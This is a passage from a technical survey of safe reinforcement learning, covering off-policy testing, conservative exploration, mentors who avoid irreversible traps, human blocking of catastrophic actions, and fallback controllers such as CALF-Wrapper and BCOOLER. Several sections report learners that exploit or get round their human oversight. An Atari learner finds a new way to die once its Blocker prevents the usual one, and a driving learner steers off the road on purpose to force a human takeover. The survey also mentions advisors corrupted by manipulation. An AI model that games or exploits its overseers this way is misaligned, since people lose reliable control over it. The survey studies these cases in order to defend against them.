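Importance sampling works poorly for long episodes because it multiplies the weights of all the actions in an episode. If the candidate is 10% more likely than the base policy to take each recorded action, a 100-step episode gets a weight of almost 14,000, and a few such episodes can dominate the estimate. According to Laroche and colleagues, the amount of data required grows exponentially with the length of the task.

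Testing many candidates on the same records means some will pass by luck. *SNPL* (2025) narrows the candidates down, then corrects the lower limits to account for that selection. It picks the most promising policy that passes on every measure the designer wants to protect, and returns the base policy if none does.

Cohen, Yu and Wright (2018), in *Diverse Exploration for Fast and Safe Policy Improvement*, point out that records from one policy give precise estimates only for similar policies, so a very different candidate may fail the test just because its estimate is uncertain. They therefore run several policies that have passed, give each an equal share of the episodes, and use the more varied records to test the next round of candidates. This helps only when there are several good but different ways to do the task.

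Their guarantee applies to each round separately. At 95% confidence per round, and with independent errors, there is a 64% chance that at least one policy in 20 rounds falls below the required return. Their statistical test also assumes that the average estimate is roughly normally distributed. This may be false, so earlier work calls policies that pass the test only "semi-safe".

### Saving up reward to spend on exploration

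A similar guarantee can apply while a learner collects its own data. In conservative exploration, the learner's total reward must never fall below a set share of what the base policy would have earned by then. *Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a company that wants to try new web pages but cannot afford to be more than 10% below its usual revenue at any time.

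Suppose the base policy earns 100 points per episode, and the floor is 90% of what it would have earned over the same number of episodes. Each episode of the base policy then puts the learner 10 points further above the floor, so after 50 episodes it has 5,000 points and the floor is 4,500. An episode that earns nothing still raises the floor by 90, so the learner can meet the floor after five such episodes (4,950) but not after six (5,040).

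The same savings would cover 50 episodes worth 80 each, so the learner can run many more mild experiments than drastic ones. The calculation also assumes that no episode can score below zero. An episode worth −1,000 would use up the savings from 109 base episodes, and the learner would need information in advance that such a loss was possible.

Wu and colleagues' algorithm, Conservative UCB, picks the option with the highest plausible reward. Before trying it, the algorithm adds up the lowest plausible rewards of this option and all its earlier choices. If the total is above the floor, it tries the option, and otherwise it uses the default. The floor increases the learner's total loss by an amount roughly proportional to 1/α, where α is the share of reward the learner may lose, so allowing 5% instead of 10% roughly doubles that amount. Wu and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do much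 better in the worst case. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) uses the same kind of floor when the right choice varies from one customer to the next.

In these problems, one choice has no effect on the next. The idea is harder to apply when actions change the state, as Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020) explain in *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*. If a learner drives a delivery van into a traffic jam and hands control back to the base policy, the base policy won't immediately earn its usual amount, so the learner may be unable to rebuild its savings. The problem is smaller when every episode starts afresh, because the base policy then earns its usual average.

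Reward saved up in earlier episodes can also offset one terrible episode. In *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2023) argue that fifty good walks do not make up for one that damages the robot. They require the expected reward of every episode to stay above the floor. Their algorithm, StepMix, blends the base policy with an exploratory one so that even a pessimistic estimate of the blend's expected reward meets the floor. For problems with finitely many states and actions, they prove that this stricter rule adds only a fixed amount to the total loss, apart from logarithmic factors. That amount quadruples each time the gap between the floor and the base policy's return is halved.

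Like a cost budget, even this floor limits only an expectation, so an occasional episode can still end in disaster.

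## Asking a person when mistakes cannot be undone

Reward accumulated in earlier episodes cannot make up for a permanent mistake, such as wrecking a spacecraft. The learner can't find out that such an action is dangerous by trying it, so it has to learn this another way, often from a person. That person, such as a pilot, surgeon or safety driver, then serves as the base policy. Researchers call this person a mentor, advisor, overseer or parent. A person's time is expensive, so the learner should need less help as it learns.

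### Why a learner cannot find traps alone

Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, describes a world where one action gives a reward of 1 every time and the other leads to a state that gives no reward forever, which Kosoy calls a trap. In a second world, the effects of the two actions are swapped. A learner that doesn't know which world it is in has no safe way to find out. Most proofs about reinforcement learning avoid this problem by assuming that every mistake is reversible or that someone resets the system after each episode.

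Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove more generally that an asymptotically optimal agent ends up either destroyed or incapacitated with probability 1. An agent is asymptotically optimal if, in any computable world, it eventually does as well as any agent could from its current position. Even an agent stuck in a trap can meet this standard, because no agent could do better from there.

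Their proof assumes that the real world contains no "heaven", meaning that no sequence of actions leads to near-maximal reward for ever. It then goes roughly as follows:

1. Suppose the agent jumps off a certain ledge five times and never again, though it keeps coming back to the ledge.
2. Another computable world is identical up to that point, but there a sixth jump brings the maximum reward for ever.
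3. The agent's experience is the same in both worlds, so it never makes the sixth jump in the other world either.
4. In that world it keeps earning less than it could, so it is not asymptotically optimal after all.

The agent must therefore try every computable plan repeatedly in every recognisable situation that keeps recurring. If a plan has a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time, the agent has about a 5% chance of surviving 300 attempts and a 0.004% chance of surviving 1,000. It can avoid destruction only if such opportunities stop arising. Cohen and colleagues call the loss of these opportunities incapacitation, because an advanced agent in the real world would normally be able to destroy itself.

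The theorem gives no timescale for this, and it applies only to agents that rule out no computable world in advance. A robot with prior knowledge that ledges will stay as dangerous as they are today doesn't have to keep testing them. But an agent with realistic uncertainty must still either forgo some knowledge or take a risk.

An agent could instead maximise expected reward given its beliefs, and stop exploring when the likely benefit no longer outweighs the likely loss. Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable, but the amount of exploration then depends on the agent's initial beliefs, and almost any policy is optimal under some initial beliefs. Maximising expected reward therefore doesn't ensure the right amount of caution.

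Some exploration is also safe. Someone trying a new dish may not know whether they will like it, but can be confident that it isn't poisonous. ActSafe and SOOPER explore this way, but they need to start with a policy already known to be safe.

### Leaving the exploration to a mentor

Cohen and colleagues conclude that a trusted party should do the exploring. Their agent, Mentee, usually takes the action with the highest expected reward under its beliefs. To explore, it hands control to a mentor and watches. It is more likely to do this when it expects to learn more. Because there is only a finite amount to learn, the probability of a handover goes to zero. In the long run, Mentee gets at least as much reward as the mentor would from the same position.

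A simplified version of Mentee ran on a 10 × 10 grid where an agent that entered a trap lost 30 points on every step from then on. The mentor avoided the traps but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 simulations, Mentee outscored both the mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. The mentor acted on about 7% of Mentee's steps. Mentee's guarantee covers only its exploration, so it could still walk into a trap when acting on a mistaken belief.

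Kosoy proves that a learner can approach the best possible policy even with a poor advisor. The advisor must never enter a trap and must have at least a small probability of choosing a best long-term action in every state. Someone who picks at random among the safe actions would qualify.

The learner starts with a finite list of hypotheses about how the world works and how the advisor behaves. It picks one at random, with more likely ones picked more often, and follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while. Before each action, it checks the hypotheses that are still plausible. If the advisor would never take that action under any one of them, the action might lead to a trap, so the advisor acts instead.

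Total loss relative to the best policy grows in proportion to 1/(1−γ)^(3/4), and the number of requests for help grows in proportion to 1/(1−γ)^(1/4). Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.9999 makes the learner plan about 100 times as far ahead. The limit on total loss then grows about 32-fold, so the limit on average loss per step falls to about a third of its earlier value, while requests for help only about triple.

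The proof requires a finite number of states and actions, and the true world must be among the learner's hypotheses. The advisor must also be safe, even in states that only the learner would reach. Having ten times as many hypotheses makes the upper bound on loss about 32 times as high.

An earlier version of the idea, *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, allows for an advisor who becomes "corrupt", for instance because someone manipulates the operator or sabotages the communication channel. It assumes that the advisor avoids corruption as if the worst possible outcome would follow, which it calls much too strong an assumption. It also points out that the advisor's knowledge limits what anyone can guarantee. If the same action is a trap in some worlds and essential in others, and neither the advisor nor the learner can tell which world they are in, asking for help won't solve the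 problem.

### Asking when a state is unlike past experience

In the real world, a learner rarely sees exactly the same state twice. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, therefore let the learner apply the mentor's answers to similar states. As in PI-SRL, distance from stored states determines what is unfamiliar. At each step, the learner does the following:

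1. It predicts what the mentor would do, based on earlier answers.
2. It finds the nearest stored state in which the mentor took that action.
3. If that state is more than a distance ε away, it asks the mentor, follows the answer and stores it.
4. Otherwise, it takes the predicted action. It also asks at random times to improve its predictions.

The main assumption is that advice becomes less reliable only gradually with distance. If two states are a distance *x* apart, using the mentor's action from one in the other changes the chance of a catastrophe by at most L × *x*, for some constant L. The added risk over the whole task is therefore at most

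L × ε × (the expected number of wrong predictions).

If L is 1, ε is 0.001 and the learner makes 30 wrong predictions, the chance of a catastrophe rises by at most 3 percentage points. The learner uses a smaller ε for longer tasks. Because ε shrinks faster than the number of wrong predictions grows, the total added risk goes to zero as the planned length of the task increases.

Plaut and colleagues then prove that the learner's average reward approaches the mentor's. The learner rarely ends up in states that the mentor would have avoided, and it mostly acts as the mentor would in the states it reaches.

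Over T steps with *n* state variables, the total reward lost and the number of questions both grow roughly as

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)).

If we ignore constant and logarithmic factors, the learner would need to ask about 32,000 questions in a million steps with one variable and about 530,000 with ten. Halving the share of steps on which it asks would take a task 16 times as long with one variable and about 4 million times as long with ten. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. They suggest starting with recorded data, so that the mentor doesn't have to cover the whole range of states.

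The learner in this setting never observes rewards and aims only to match the mentor. This work therefore shows how a learner can become independent of a safe person, but not how it can outperform that person.

### Making the unfamiliar look expensive

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) makes an agent cautious by changing what it believes about rewards. Its real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but it believes rewards as low as −L are possible. After a long run of good rewards, it believes that trying something new could cause a much larger loss than gain. A mentor takes over whenever the agent's best expected value, averaged over future steps, falls to −1 or below.

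Suppose L is 99 and the agent assigns a 2% chance to getting −99 at every future step. Its expected value is then at most 0.98 × 1 − 0.02 × 99 = −1, and the mentor takes over. With L = 999, a 0.2% chance is enough.

Unfamiliar events lower the expected value because the agent's beliefs include worlds in which the reward drops to −L once a certain event occurs. The agent gives these worlds more weight if a short program can recognise the event. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that if L is large enough, the agent's own policy will never be the first to trigger such an event, so it won't happen unless a mentor triggers it.

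This covers traps only if a program can recognise the fatal action from the history so far. If the damage shows up only in the next observation, the theorem ensures that a mentor takes over at that point, which may be too late. The required L doubles with every extra bit in the program that recognises the event, so a program 20 bits longer needs an L about a million times as large.

The agent also follows each mentor at random times, and it eventually does at least about as well as the best mentor almost all the time. But it treats good and bad surprises alike. Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that the agent may be unable to reach an outcome that requires more skill than any mentor has. The exact algorithm is also impossible to compute.

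The four guarantees require different things of the mentor. The last column leaves out logarithmic factors, and its entry for Kosoy refers to planning 100 times as far ahead.

| Work | What the mentor must do | What the learner approaches | Help needed if the task is 100 times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | Explore safely | At least the mentor's reward | No rate given |
| Kosoy | Avoid every trap and sometimes choose a best action | The best possible reward | 3 times as much |
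| Plaut and colleagues | Give advice that also works in similar states | The mentor's reward | 32 times with one variable, 81 with ten |
| Ebtekar and Cohen | Never cause the event to be avoided | At least the best mentor's reward | 22 times as much |

### A person who watches every move

These learners decide when to ask. In *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017), a person instead watches every action, blocks the catastrophic ones and substitutes safe ones. The learner receives a penalty for each blocked action. A neural network called the Blocker learns to imitate the person's decisions, then takes over the supervision permanently.

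Two of the researchers spent about 4.5 hours supervising learners in three Atari games, which were slowed down so that a person could keep up. A catastrophe meant moving the paddle near the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting the player's own barriers in Space Invaders, or losing a life on the first level of Road Runner. The overseer could prevent each of these at the last moment, so they didn't need to be good at the game.

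The learner had no catastrophes in Pong or Space Invaders and still played well. The Pong Blocker even stopped a learner that had been trained to seek out catastrophes. In Road Runner, supervision reduced deaths from one every 200 frames to one every 10,000, but did not eliminate them.

An earlier Road Runner Blocker had failed more seriously. Dying at the right moment lets the player repeat the first level and collect more points there. The Blocker prevented the usual way of dying on purpose, but after 16 million frames the learner found another. It waited in the top right corner for the Coyote to kill it, and the death rate rose almost to the level without supervision. Saunders and colleagues then spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the 20,000 labelled frames and retrained the Blocker, which cut the average death rate by a factor of 20.

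Supervision also remained necessary after the learner had become good at the game. In Pong, learners that received large penalties for catastrophes, but whose actions nobody blocked, never stopped causing them. Even after a learner had mastered the game, its probability of choosing a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and three in ten. When Saunders and colleagues switched off learning, the rate of attempted catastrophes fell, which suggests that the learner had kept forgetting to avoid them as it trained.

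The time a person needs to spend is

(seconds per observation) × (observations per catastrophe) × (catastrophes needed for training).

For Pong this was 0.8 × 166 × 120 seconds, or about four hours. If the learner had already been good at avoiding catastrophes, attempting one only every 100,000 observations, the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days. For Montezuma's Revenge, where dangerous ledges are spread over many rooms, Saunders and colleagues estimate at least a year.

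### Obeying first and improving later

The Blocker prevents harm but does not teach the learner how to play better. *PARENTING* (Frye and Feige, 2019) uses one person's judgement both to prevent harm and to teach. In unfamiliar surroundings, the learner proposes two actions to this person, called the parent, who picks one or rejects both. The learner asks with probability p^f, where *f* is the number of times it has already asked there. With p = 0.5, it always asks the first time, half the time after one question and a quarter of the time after two.

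In a small grid world surrounded by water, Frye and Feige counted deaths before the learner found the best route, averaged over 1,000 runs:

| Training method | Deaths | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 2,300 | 0 |
| Feedback only after acting | 47 | 51 |
| Asks first, p = 0.5 | 15 | 31 |
| Asks first, p = 0.99 | 0.6 | 49 |

Asking before acting prevented nearly all the deaths, with about as many questions as asking for feedback afterwards.

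A learner that only obeys its parent can't outperform it, so Frye and Feige add a stage called maturation. The learner shows the parent pairs of clips of its behaviour that start from the same state. The parent prefers the clip with the higher total reward, including the reward the parent could earn from the final state onward. With one-step clips, the learner therefore picks the action with the highest advantage over the parent's policy. Longer clips reveal gains that take several steps, such as the faster route behind the door that the base policy never uses.

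Frye and Feige tested this in a simulated garden. The parent policy walked clockwise and watered the dry plants, achieving about two waterings in ten steps. Ordinary reinforcement learning achieved more than five, but only after they had removed a dangerous shortcut from the garden. With the shortcut still there, and with 1,000 comparisons at each of four clip lengths, the learner far outperformed its parent and came close to that score.

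The parent in these experiments was a program that scored every clip exactly. A person who took ten seconds per comparison would need about 11 hours for the 4,000 comparisons, and would sometimes misjudge what could happen after a clip ended. The result shows that a safe guide does not have to limit the learner's ability, as long as the guide can recognise a better outcome.

### Interventions in driving and robotics

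In driving, the person usually takes the wheel instead of choosing between clips. The learner can then infer that the person disliked what was happening and that the person's action was better. *HAIM-DRL* (2024) relies on the second inference and trains the learner to value the person's action above all others wherever the person intervened. This works if the person is right, but makes it hard for the learner to discover when its own action was better.

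RLIF, a method described in *UniIntervene++* (2026), uses only the first lesson. It penalizes the learner when an intervention starts, so the person's correction need not be near-optimal. Xue and colleagues' value-based rule likewise let driving learners outperform their weaker teachers, though those teachers were trained policies, not people.

A learner can also exploit the person's help. *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization* (2022) warns that a learner near the edge of the road may deliberately steer off it, because this forces the human to take over and drive well. The method therefore penalizes the learner mildly at the first step of each takeover, based on how much its action differs from the human's.

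The expert's own safety also matters. In the simulated driving tests in *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots* (2025), a trained policy stood in for the human expert. That policy completed about 80% of its drives and crashed in about 10%, which is too often for a safe base policy. The new method did need less intervention than an earlier one.

On real robots, AutoSERL replaced the human supervisor with fixed rules. *UniIntervene++* instead trains a second policy alongside the robot's own to decide when to intervene, what to do and when to return control. The second policy saves labour, but it can have blind spots like the Blocker's, so the person who remains as a safety backstop still has to be ready to act.

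### Slow, inattentive and mistaken people

A person takes time to react. Suppose the car from the earlier example is driving towards the lorry at 20 m/s and accelerating at 2 m/s², and the safety driver needs 1.5 seconds to notice the danger and brake. The car covers 32 m in that time and needs another 53 m to stop, so the driver must start reacting 85 m from the lorry. An automatic check every half-second can wait until the car is 54 m away. Saunders and colleagues conclude that their method can't work for tasks that are too fast for a person, unless someone can slow the tasks down.

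Delay also makes it harder to tell which action was wrong. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2026) describes a method that counts states as bad from shortly before the expert intervenes until shortly before the expert hands back control. If the expert reacts late, the mistake may have happened before the first state counted as bad. According to the study, learning from interventions works well only if the expert intervenes consistently.

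The overseer will find it harder to stay attentive as the learner improves. In the Pong experiment, the overseer had to block an action about every two minutes at first. If the learner attempted such an action only once per 100,000 observations, at 0.8 seconds per observation, the overseer would wait about 22 hours between attempts. Saunders and colleagues suggest letting the person rest while the learner is in familiar situations, but the system that calls the person back must then never miss a new danger.

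It is easier to be a good mentor than a good overseer, because a mentor who takes control only has to know one safe action, while an overseer has to recognise every dangerous action the learner might propose. Cohen and colleagues point out that a mentor may avoid a dangerous sequence of actions just because it is complicated and unfamiliar, but fail to recognise the danger when someone else proposes it.

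Even a good mentor may be wrong in a state that only the learner would have reached. For example, a pilot who has never stalled an aircraft may not know how to recover when the learner hands over control in a stall. Ebtekar and Cohen name this as an open problem for their own guarantee, because each mentor has to act in situations that result from what other policies have done.

Relying on similarity can also lead a learner to act when it should ask. Plaut and colleagues give the example of a 3 mm and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray, which usually carry about the same risk of cancer. If the risk rose sharply just above 3 mm, a learner that compared only sizes would wrongly apply the mentor's answer for the smaller spot to the larger one.

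One remedy is to let the learner correct the person's answers. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) proves a limit on the total loss of a learner that does this. Part of the limit depends on the number of answers the learner has requested rather than the total number of decisions. But the learner needs experience with similar cases to learn how to correct an answer, and it has none the first time a dangerous situation arises.

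If no competent person is available, the learner may be able to abstain instead. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) studies a learner that can abstain from any decision, when one decision doesn't affect the next. If the cases come independently from the same source, caution in unfamiliar cases can keep the average loss falling towards zero. But if every case is far from anything the learner knows to be safe, it has no safe way to find out when acting would be worthwhile. Abstaining, like an emergency stop, must itself be safe.

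## Testing the result and deciding whether to keep the base policy

Most of the guarantees so far depend on assumptions that nobody can fully check, such as that the model is accurate, the critic is calibrated, or the mentor is safe in every state. A designer therefore has to test the trained system before relying on it.

### Three runs from each start

The designer stops all training and picks starting states like those the system will meet in use. From each one, the designer runs the base policy alone, the learner alone and the combined policy. A simulator can also repeat the same random events, such as gusts of wind, in all three runs. The learner alone may be dangerous, so its runs belong in a simulator or in a place where a failure does little damage. The report should then list these results separately:

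1. the reward in each of the three kinds of run
2. the harms during training, including any that happened while someone was training the base policy
3. the harms after training, in each of the three kinds of run
4. the takeover rate

Yang, Simão and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration*, suggest two ways to compare a learner's training harm with that of an unprotected learner that starts from scratch. The first is how much closer its cost is to the safety budget in the first episodes, and the second is how much sooner its cost comes within that budget. Both depend on how badly the unprotected learner does, so the report should also give the raw count of harms.

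Testing every policy from the same starts removes much of the effect of luck. In one pendulum test by Malaniya and colleagues, the base policy averaged −373.3 and a combined policy −372.2, each with a margin of error of about 53 points. Both ran from the same 100 starts, and comparing them start by start showed a statistically significant difference that could not be detected from those margins alone. The difference was only about one point, too small to matter in practice.

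### How many runs are enough

If a policy fails in a share *p* of runs, the chance of *n* independent runs without a failure is (1−p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest failure rate that the test cannot rule out with 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

| Runs without a failure | Highest failure rate not ruled out |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
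| 3,000 | 0.1% |

At ten minutes a run, 3,000 runs take 500 hours. A single failure raises the number of runs needed to show a failure rate below 1% from about 300 to 473. The designer has to set the number of runs and the number of permitted failures before testing, because someone who restarts the count after every failure will eventually get 300 runs in a row without a failure from almost any policy.

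A short test can easily miss a real problem. In the floor and ledge example, the robot whose rule sometimes misses the ledge falls in 0.245% of runs instead of 0.1%, but it has a 48% chance of completing 300 runs without a fall. The long test can reject a good policy, since one that fails in only 0.01% of runs has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 3,000 runs.

The runs must also be independent. Starting a simulator without randomness from the same state 3,000 times gives the same run each time. Testing one trained learner doesn't cover a retrained one, because training with different random numbers produces a different policy.

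Starting some runs at the moment of takeover can save time. Suppose takeovers happen in 2% of runs, at most once per run, and the base policy recovers in all 300 test takeovers. Its failure rate after a takeover is then below about 1%, so these failures affect at most about 0.02% of runs. This estimate holds only if the test takeovers resemble real ones, and it excludes failures from dangers that the rule misses.

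### From symptom to cause

| Symptom | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The takeover rate never falls | The rule is too cautious, or the learner's training ignores what takeovers cost | In a simulator, carry out the blocked actions and then let the base policy act. If harm is rare, the rule is too cautious. If it is common, look at how the training data record takeovers. |
| The combined policy does well but the learner alone does badly | The learner depends on takeovers | See whether the learner's failures begin in states where the base policy would have taken over. |
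| Harms cluster just after takeovers | Takeovers come too late, or the base policy can't handle those states | Replay the runs with each takeover a few steps earlier. If the harms continue, the base policy is probably the problem. |
| The combined policy does no better than the base policy | The learner rarely acts, or acts only where there is little to gain | Use the base policy's logs to see how much reward it loses outside safety-critical states. |

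A falling takeover rate may mean that the learner is staying out of danger or that the takeover rule is missing more dangerous states. Counting harms usually shows which, provided the test is long enough.

### What removing the base policy costs

SAILR removes the override after training, while SafeExplorer keeps it. To choose between these options, a designer might weigh the steps saved against the falls added. In the ledge example, the combined policy needs 14 steps and falls in 0.1% of runs, while the learner alone needs 10 steps and falls in 3%. Removing the base policy therefore saves 4 steps but adds 0.029 falls per run. This is worthwhile only if avoiding one fall is worth less than about 138 steps (4 divided by 0.029), which is unlikely if a fall destroys the robot.

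A base policy may be worth removing if it is a person whose time is expensive or a planner that needs too much computing power. A base policy that has to act often also limits how much the learner can improve on it. But it may prevent accidents in rare states that no test included. If the learner has become good enough to need few takeovers, keeping the base policy reduces reward only slightly. A fallback that rarely acts still needs regular tests, because otherwise nobody will notice if it stops working.

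### CALF-Wrapper

CALF-Wrapper, a method from Malaniya and colleagues, keeps the base policy and switches between it and a learner that has finished training. The paper uses different terms from this report. It calls the learner the "base policy" and the trusted controller the "fallback policy".

The switch uses the learner's own estimate, V(s), of the return it can expect from state *s*. It also stores a record, V†, which starts as the estimate for the first state. At each step:

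1. In the goal region, the base policy acts.
2. Elsewhere, if V(s) is at least V† + ν, the learner acts and V(s) becomes the new record. Here ν is a fixed minimum improvement.
3. If V(s) is lower than that, the learner still acts with probability p × λᵗ, where *t* is the number of steps so far and λ is below 1.
4. Otherwise, the base policy acts.

The proof shows that the learner can act only a finite number of times. The estimates are bounded above, and each new record is at least ν higher than the last, so the number of records is finite. The number of random choices in step 3 is also finite, because its expected value is at most p/(1−λ), which is 20 for p = 1 and λ = 0.95. After the learner's last action, the base policy makes every choice. If the base policy reaches the goal from every state with at least a certain probability, so does the combined policy.

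The proof requires only that the estimates have an upper bound, not that they be accurate. When Malaniya and colleagues added random errors 200 times as large as ν, the combined policy still reached the goal in every trial, although its reward fell in two of the four tasks.

But this guarantee doesn't limit how long it takes to reach the goal. In the pendulum task, the ceiling is 0 and ν is 0.0155, so if the first estimate is −300, the proof allows about 19,000 new records, while an episode has only 200 steps. A second theorem gives a probabilistic bound on the time to reach the goal, but it requires knowing how quickly the base policy approaches the goal.

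Malaniya and colleagues tested the method in four simulated tasks: holding a pendulum upright, swinging up a pole on a cart, steering an underwater vehicle round a contaminated zone to an opening at the surface, and collecting a moving treasure before driving to a goal. They recommend a setting called Guarded, in which step 3 alone would give the learner about a tenth of the steps. These are the average returns over 100 trials with well-trained learners:

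| Task | Base policy alone | Combined policy (Guarded) | Takeover rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −373 | −203 | 85% |
| Pole on a cart | −763 | −481 | 85% |
| Underwater vehicle | −660 | −498 | 83% |
| Treasure | −30 | 33 | 56% |

Both policies in the table reached the goal in every trial, though the true failure rate in each task could still be as high as 3%. The learner alone averaged −341, −625 and −539 in the first three tasks, and reached the goal in 77%, 92% and 100% of trials. In the pendulum and underwater tasks, the combined policy did significantly better than either policy alone. The base policy chose most of the actions, but the learner could still improve the results because it was most useful early in an episode, far from the goal.

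The treasure task shows why the average score alone is not enough to judge a policy. With a setting that let the learner act on 72% of steps, the robot averaged 34 points, slightly more than with Guarded, but reached the goal in only 6% of trials. The treasure is worth 50 points, and the robot loses points only in proportion to its distance from the goal, so it can score well without reaching the goal.

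A poor learner can also make the combined policy much worse than the base policy. With underwater learners from early in training, Guarded reached the goal every time, but its average reward was −1,889, nearly three times the base policy's penalty. CALF-Wrapper doesn't guarantee a minimum reward. It also doesn't prevent violations on the way to the goal, so Malaniya and colleagues warn against treating its success rate as a measure of safety. They have not yet tested CALF-Wrapper on a physical machine.

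### Transferring control to the learner

*An Agency-Transferring Model-Free Policy Enhancement Technique* (Bolychev, Malaniya and colleagues, 2026) uses almost the same switch during training and then removes the base policy. At first, the random choices alone give the learner about 20% of the steps. The method raises *p* and λ between episodes so that this share grows steadily. Both reach 1 after 2.7 million of the 3 million training steps, and from then on the learner makes every decision.

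They tested this on the underwater and treasure tasks with two standard learning algorithms, TD3 and SAC, and trained ten learners for each combination. One of the alternatives was residual reinforcement learning, in which the learner adds a correction to the base policy's action, so the base policy has to stay. These are the percentages of episodes that reached the goal at the end of training:

| Method | Underwater, TD3 | Underwater, SAC | Treasure, TD3 | Treasure, SAC |
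|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control transferred to the learner | 99.15 | 99.45 | 94.11 | 85.05 |
| Residual learning | 95.60 | 99.10 | 76.15 | 66.62 |
| Learning without a base policy | 76.35 | 90.25 | 31.69 | 11.04 |

The base policy alone always reached the goal but did the rest of each task badly. It collected the treasure in only 17% of episodes, compared with more than 99% for the new learners. Underwater, it went an average of 0.54 units into the contaminated zone, compared with 0.01 or less for the new learners. However, the independent learner missed the goal in up to 0.85% of underwater episodes, so whether it improves on the base policy there depends on what happens to a vehicle that doesn't arrive.

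The underwater results can't show whether keeping the base policy would have been more reliable, because CALF-Wrapper's 100 successful trials are consistent with a failure rate of up to 3%. The advantage of keeping it is clearer in the treasure task, at 100% compared with 94% or 85%, although the two experiments used different learners.

Bolychev and colleagues also prove a limit on how much reliability the learner can lose when the base policy goes. Suppose the combined policy settles within a distance *d* of the goal with probability 1 − ε. The learner alone then settles within d + δ with probability at least

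1 − ε − Δ/δ,

where Δ is the expected largest gap between the paths of the two policies during an episode. If Δ is 0.05 and the designer accepts an extra distance δ of 0.5, the loss is at most 10 percentage points. A designer can estimate Δ from pairs of simulated runs. The limit can be very loose, because random events may drive two runs apart even if the policies are identical.

Removing the base policy earlier led to fewer successes, as did giving the learner too much control at the start. The method does not limit harm at any stage, so it suits tasks where a failed training episode is tolerable.

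### Cooling two commercial buildings

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) reports the clearest commercial test of a learner backed by a working controller. Researchers at DeepMind and Google worked with Trane, a maker of building management systems, on plants that chill water for air conditioning. The base policy was the existing rule-based controller, which decides which machines to run and at what settings. The learner, BCOOLER, cut energy use by about 9% at one site and 13% at the other. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) identifies the first site as a university campus and the second as a mixed-use commercial building.

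Every five minutes, BCOOLER evaluates up to 100,000 combinations of settings. Ten neural networks predict the energy use of each combination and its effect on 24 measurements that must stay within limits, such as water temperature. BCOOLER discards any combination that might break a limit, leaving a wider safety margin where the networks disagree. It usually picks the remaining combination with the lowest predicted energy use, after a penalty for uncertainty, but it explores 5% of the time.

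The existing controller took over again if BCOOLER broke a limit by more than a set tolerance or found no permitted action. The researchers and Trane could also switch BCOOLER off by hand. A person then had to switch it back on, as in the original Simplex design. Because of the tolerance, some takeovers came only after a violation, which is acceptable when water is slightly too warm but would not be when a car is too close to a lorry.

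The two controllers ran on alternate days for three months at each site, and Luo and colleagues compared hours with similar weather and demand. This approximates running two policies from the same starting states, as far as a real building allows. They left out the two hours after each change of controller so that one controller's effects would not be counted as the other's. That makes sense for measuring energy use, but a safety test should include those hours because harms may be more common then.

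BCOOLER stayed within the limits about as often as the existing controller, which also broke some of them. Luo and colleagues don't report a takeover rate, and BCOOLER always ran with the existing controller available, so the results don't show how it would perform alone. The savings were also smaller in hot weather and at high demand, when the machines were near full capacity and there was less to decide. But the comparison was fair because engineers had tuned the existing controller before the test. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes the evidence as two live field experiments, not a broad and lasting rollout.

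The base policy had produced about ten times as much data as BCOOLER, but its data turned out to be poor for training. The base policy nearly always chose the same settings, so the networks learned to ignore the settings and predict energy use from conditions alone. Luo and colleagues ended up training only on BCOOLER's data.

### Automatic takeovers in aircraft

In aviation, a system that monitors a controller and overrides it when necessary is called runtime assurance. Ancel (2024) describes NASA flight tests in which onboard safety functions of this kind detected hazards and commanded manoeuvres to avoid them. The tests are evidence that automatic takeovers can work in a real aircraft, but they don't show how much a learner can gain.

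*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control System* (2022) describes a plan for testing a neural network that flies as a wingman. A takeover system prevents collisions and keeps the aircraft inside a permitted area, and a safety pilot is ready to take control. Some of the planned flights replace the network with a scripted controller, which can put the takeover system into chosen situations that a well-trained network might rarely cause.

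Random test flights can miss a fault that occurs only in a narrow range of states. Cofer (2023) reports on a program that analysed a collision-avoidance network mathematically. The network always turned away from an aircraft flying in the same direction when it was closer than 2,750 metres, but it did not turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum distance. This kind of analysis can cover every state in a defined range, but only for properties that someone has specified.

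### When the base policy stops being safe

A base policy can become unsafe without any change to its code. In the cooling plants, dirt and mineral deposits gradually reduced the chillers' capacity, and sensors drifted until someone recalibrated them. Engineers also made several changes during the test to the software that carried out BCOOLER's commands. After such a change, even 3,000 earlier runs without a failure may be weak evidence of the present risk.

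The learner can create a new risk by adapting. At one plant, a chiller's own sensor read 2°F higher than the main sensor, whose reading had to stay at or below 45°F. BCOOLER learned to set the chiller to 47°F, which gave 45°F at the main sensor. That setting is correct only if the main sensor is accurate. If technicians recalibrated the chiller's sensor, the same setting would produce water at 47°F until BCOOLER adapted. BCOOLER retrained daily, whereas a base policy with fixed rules would not adapt at all.

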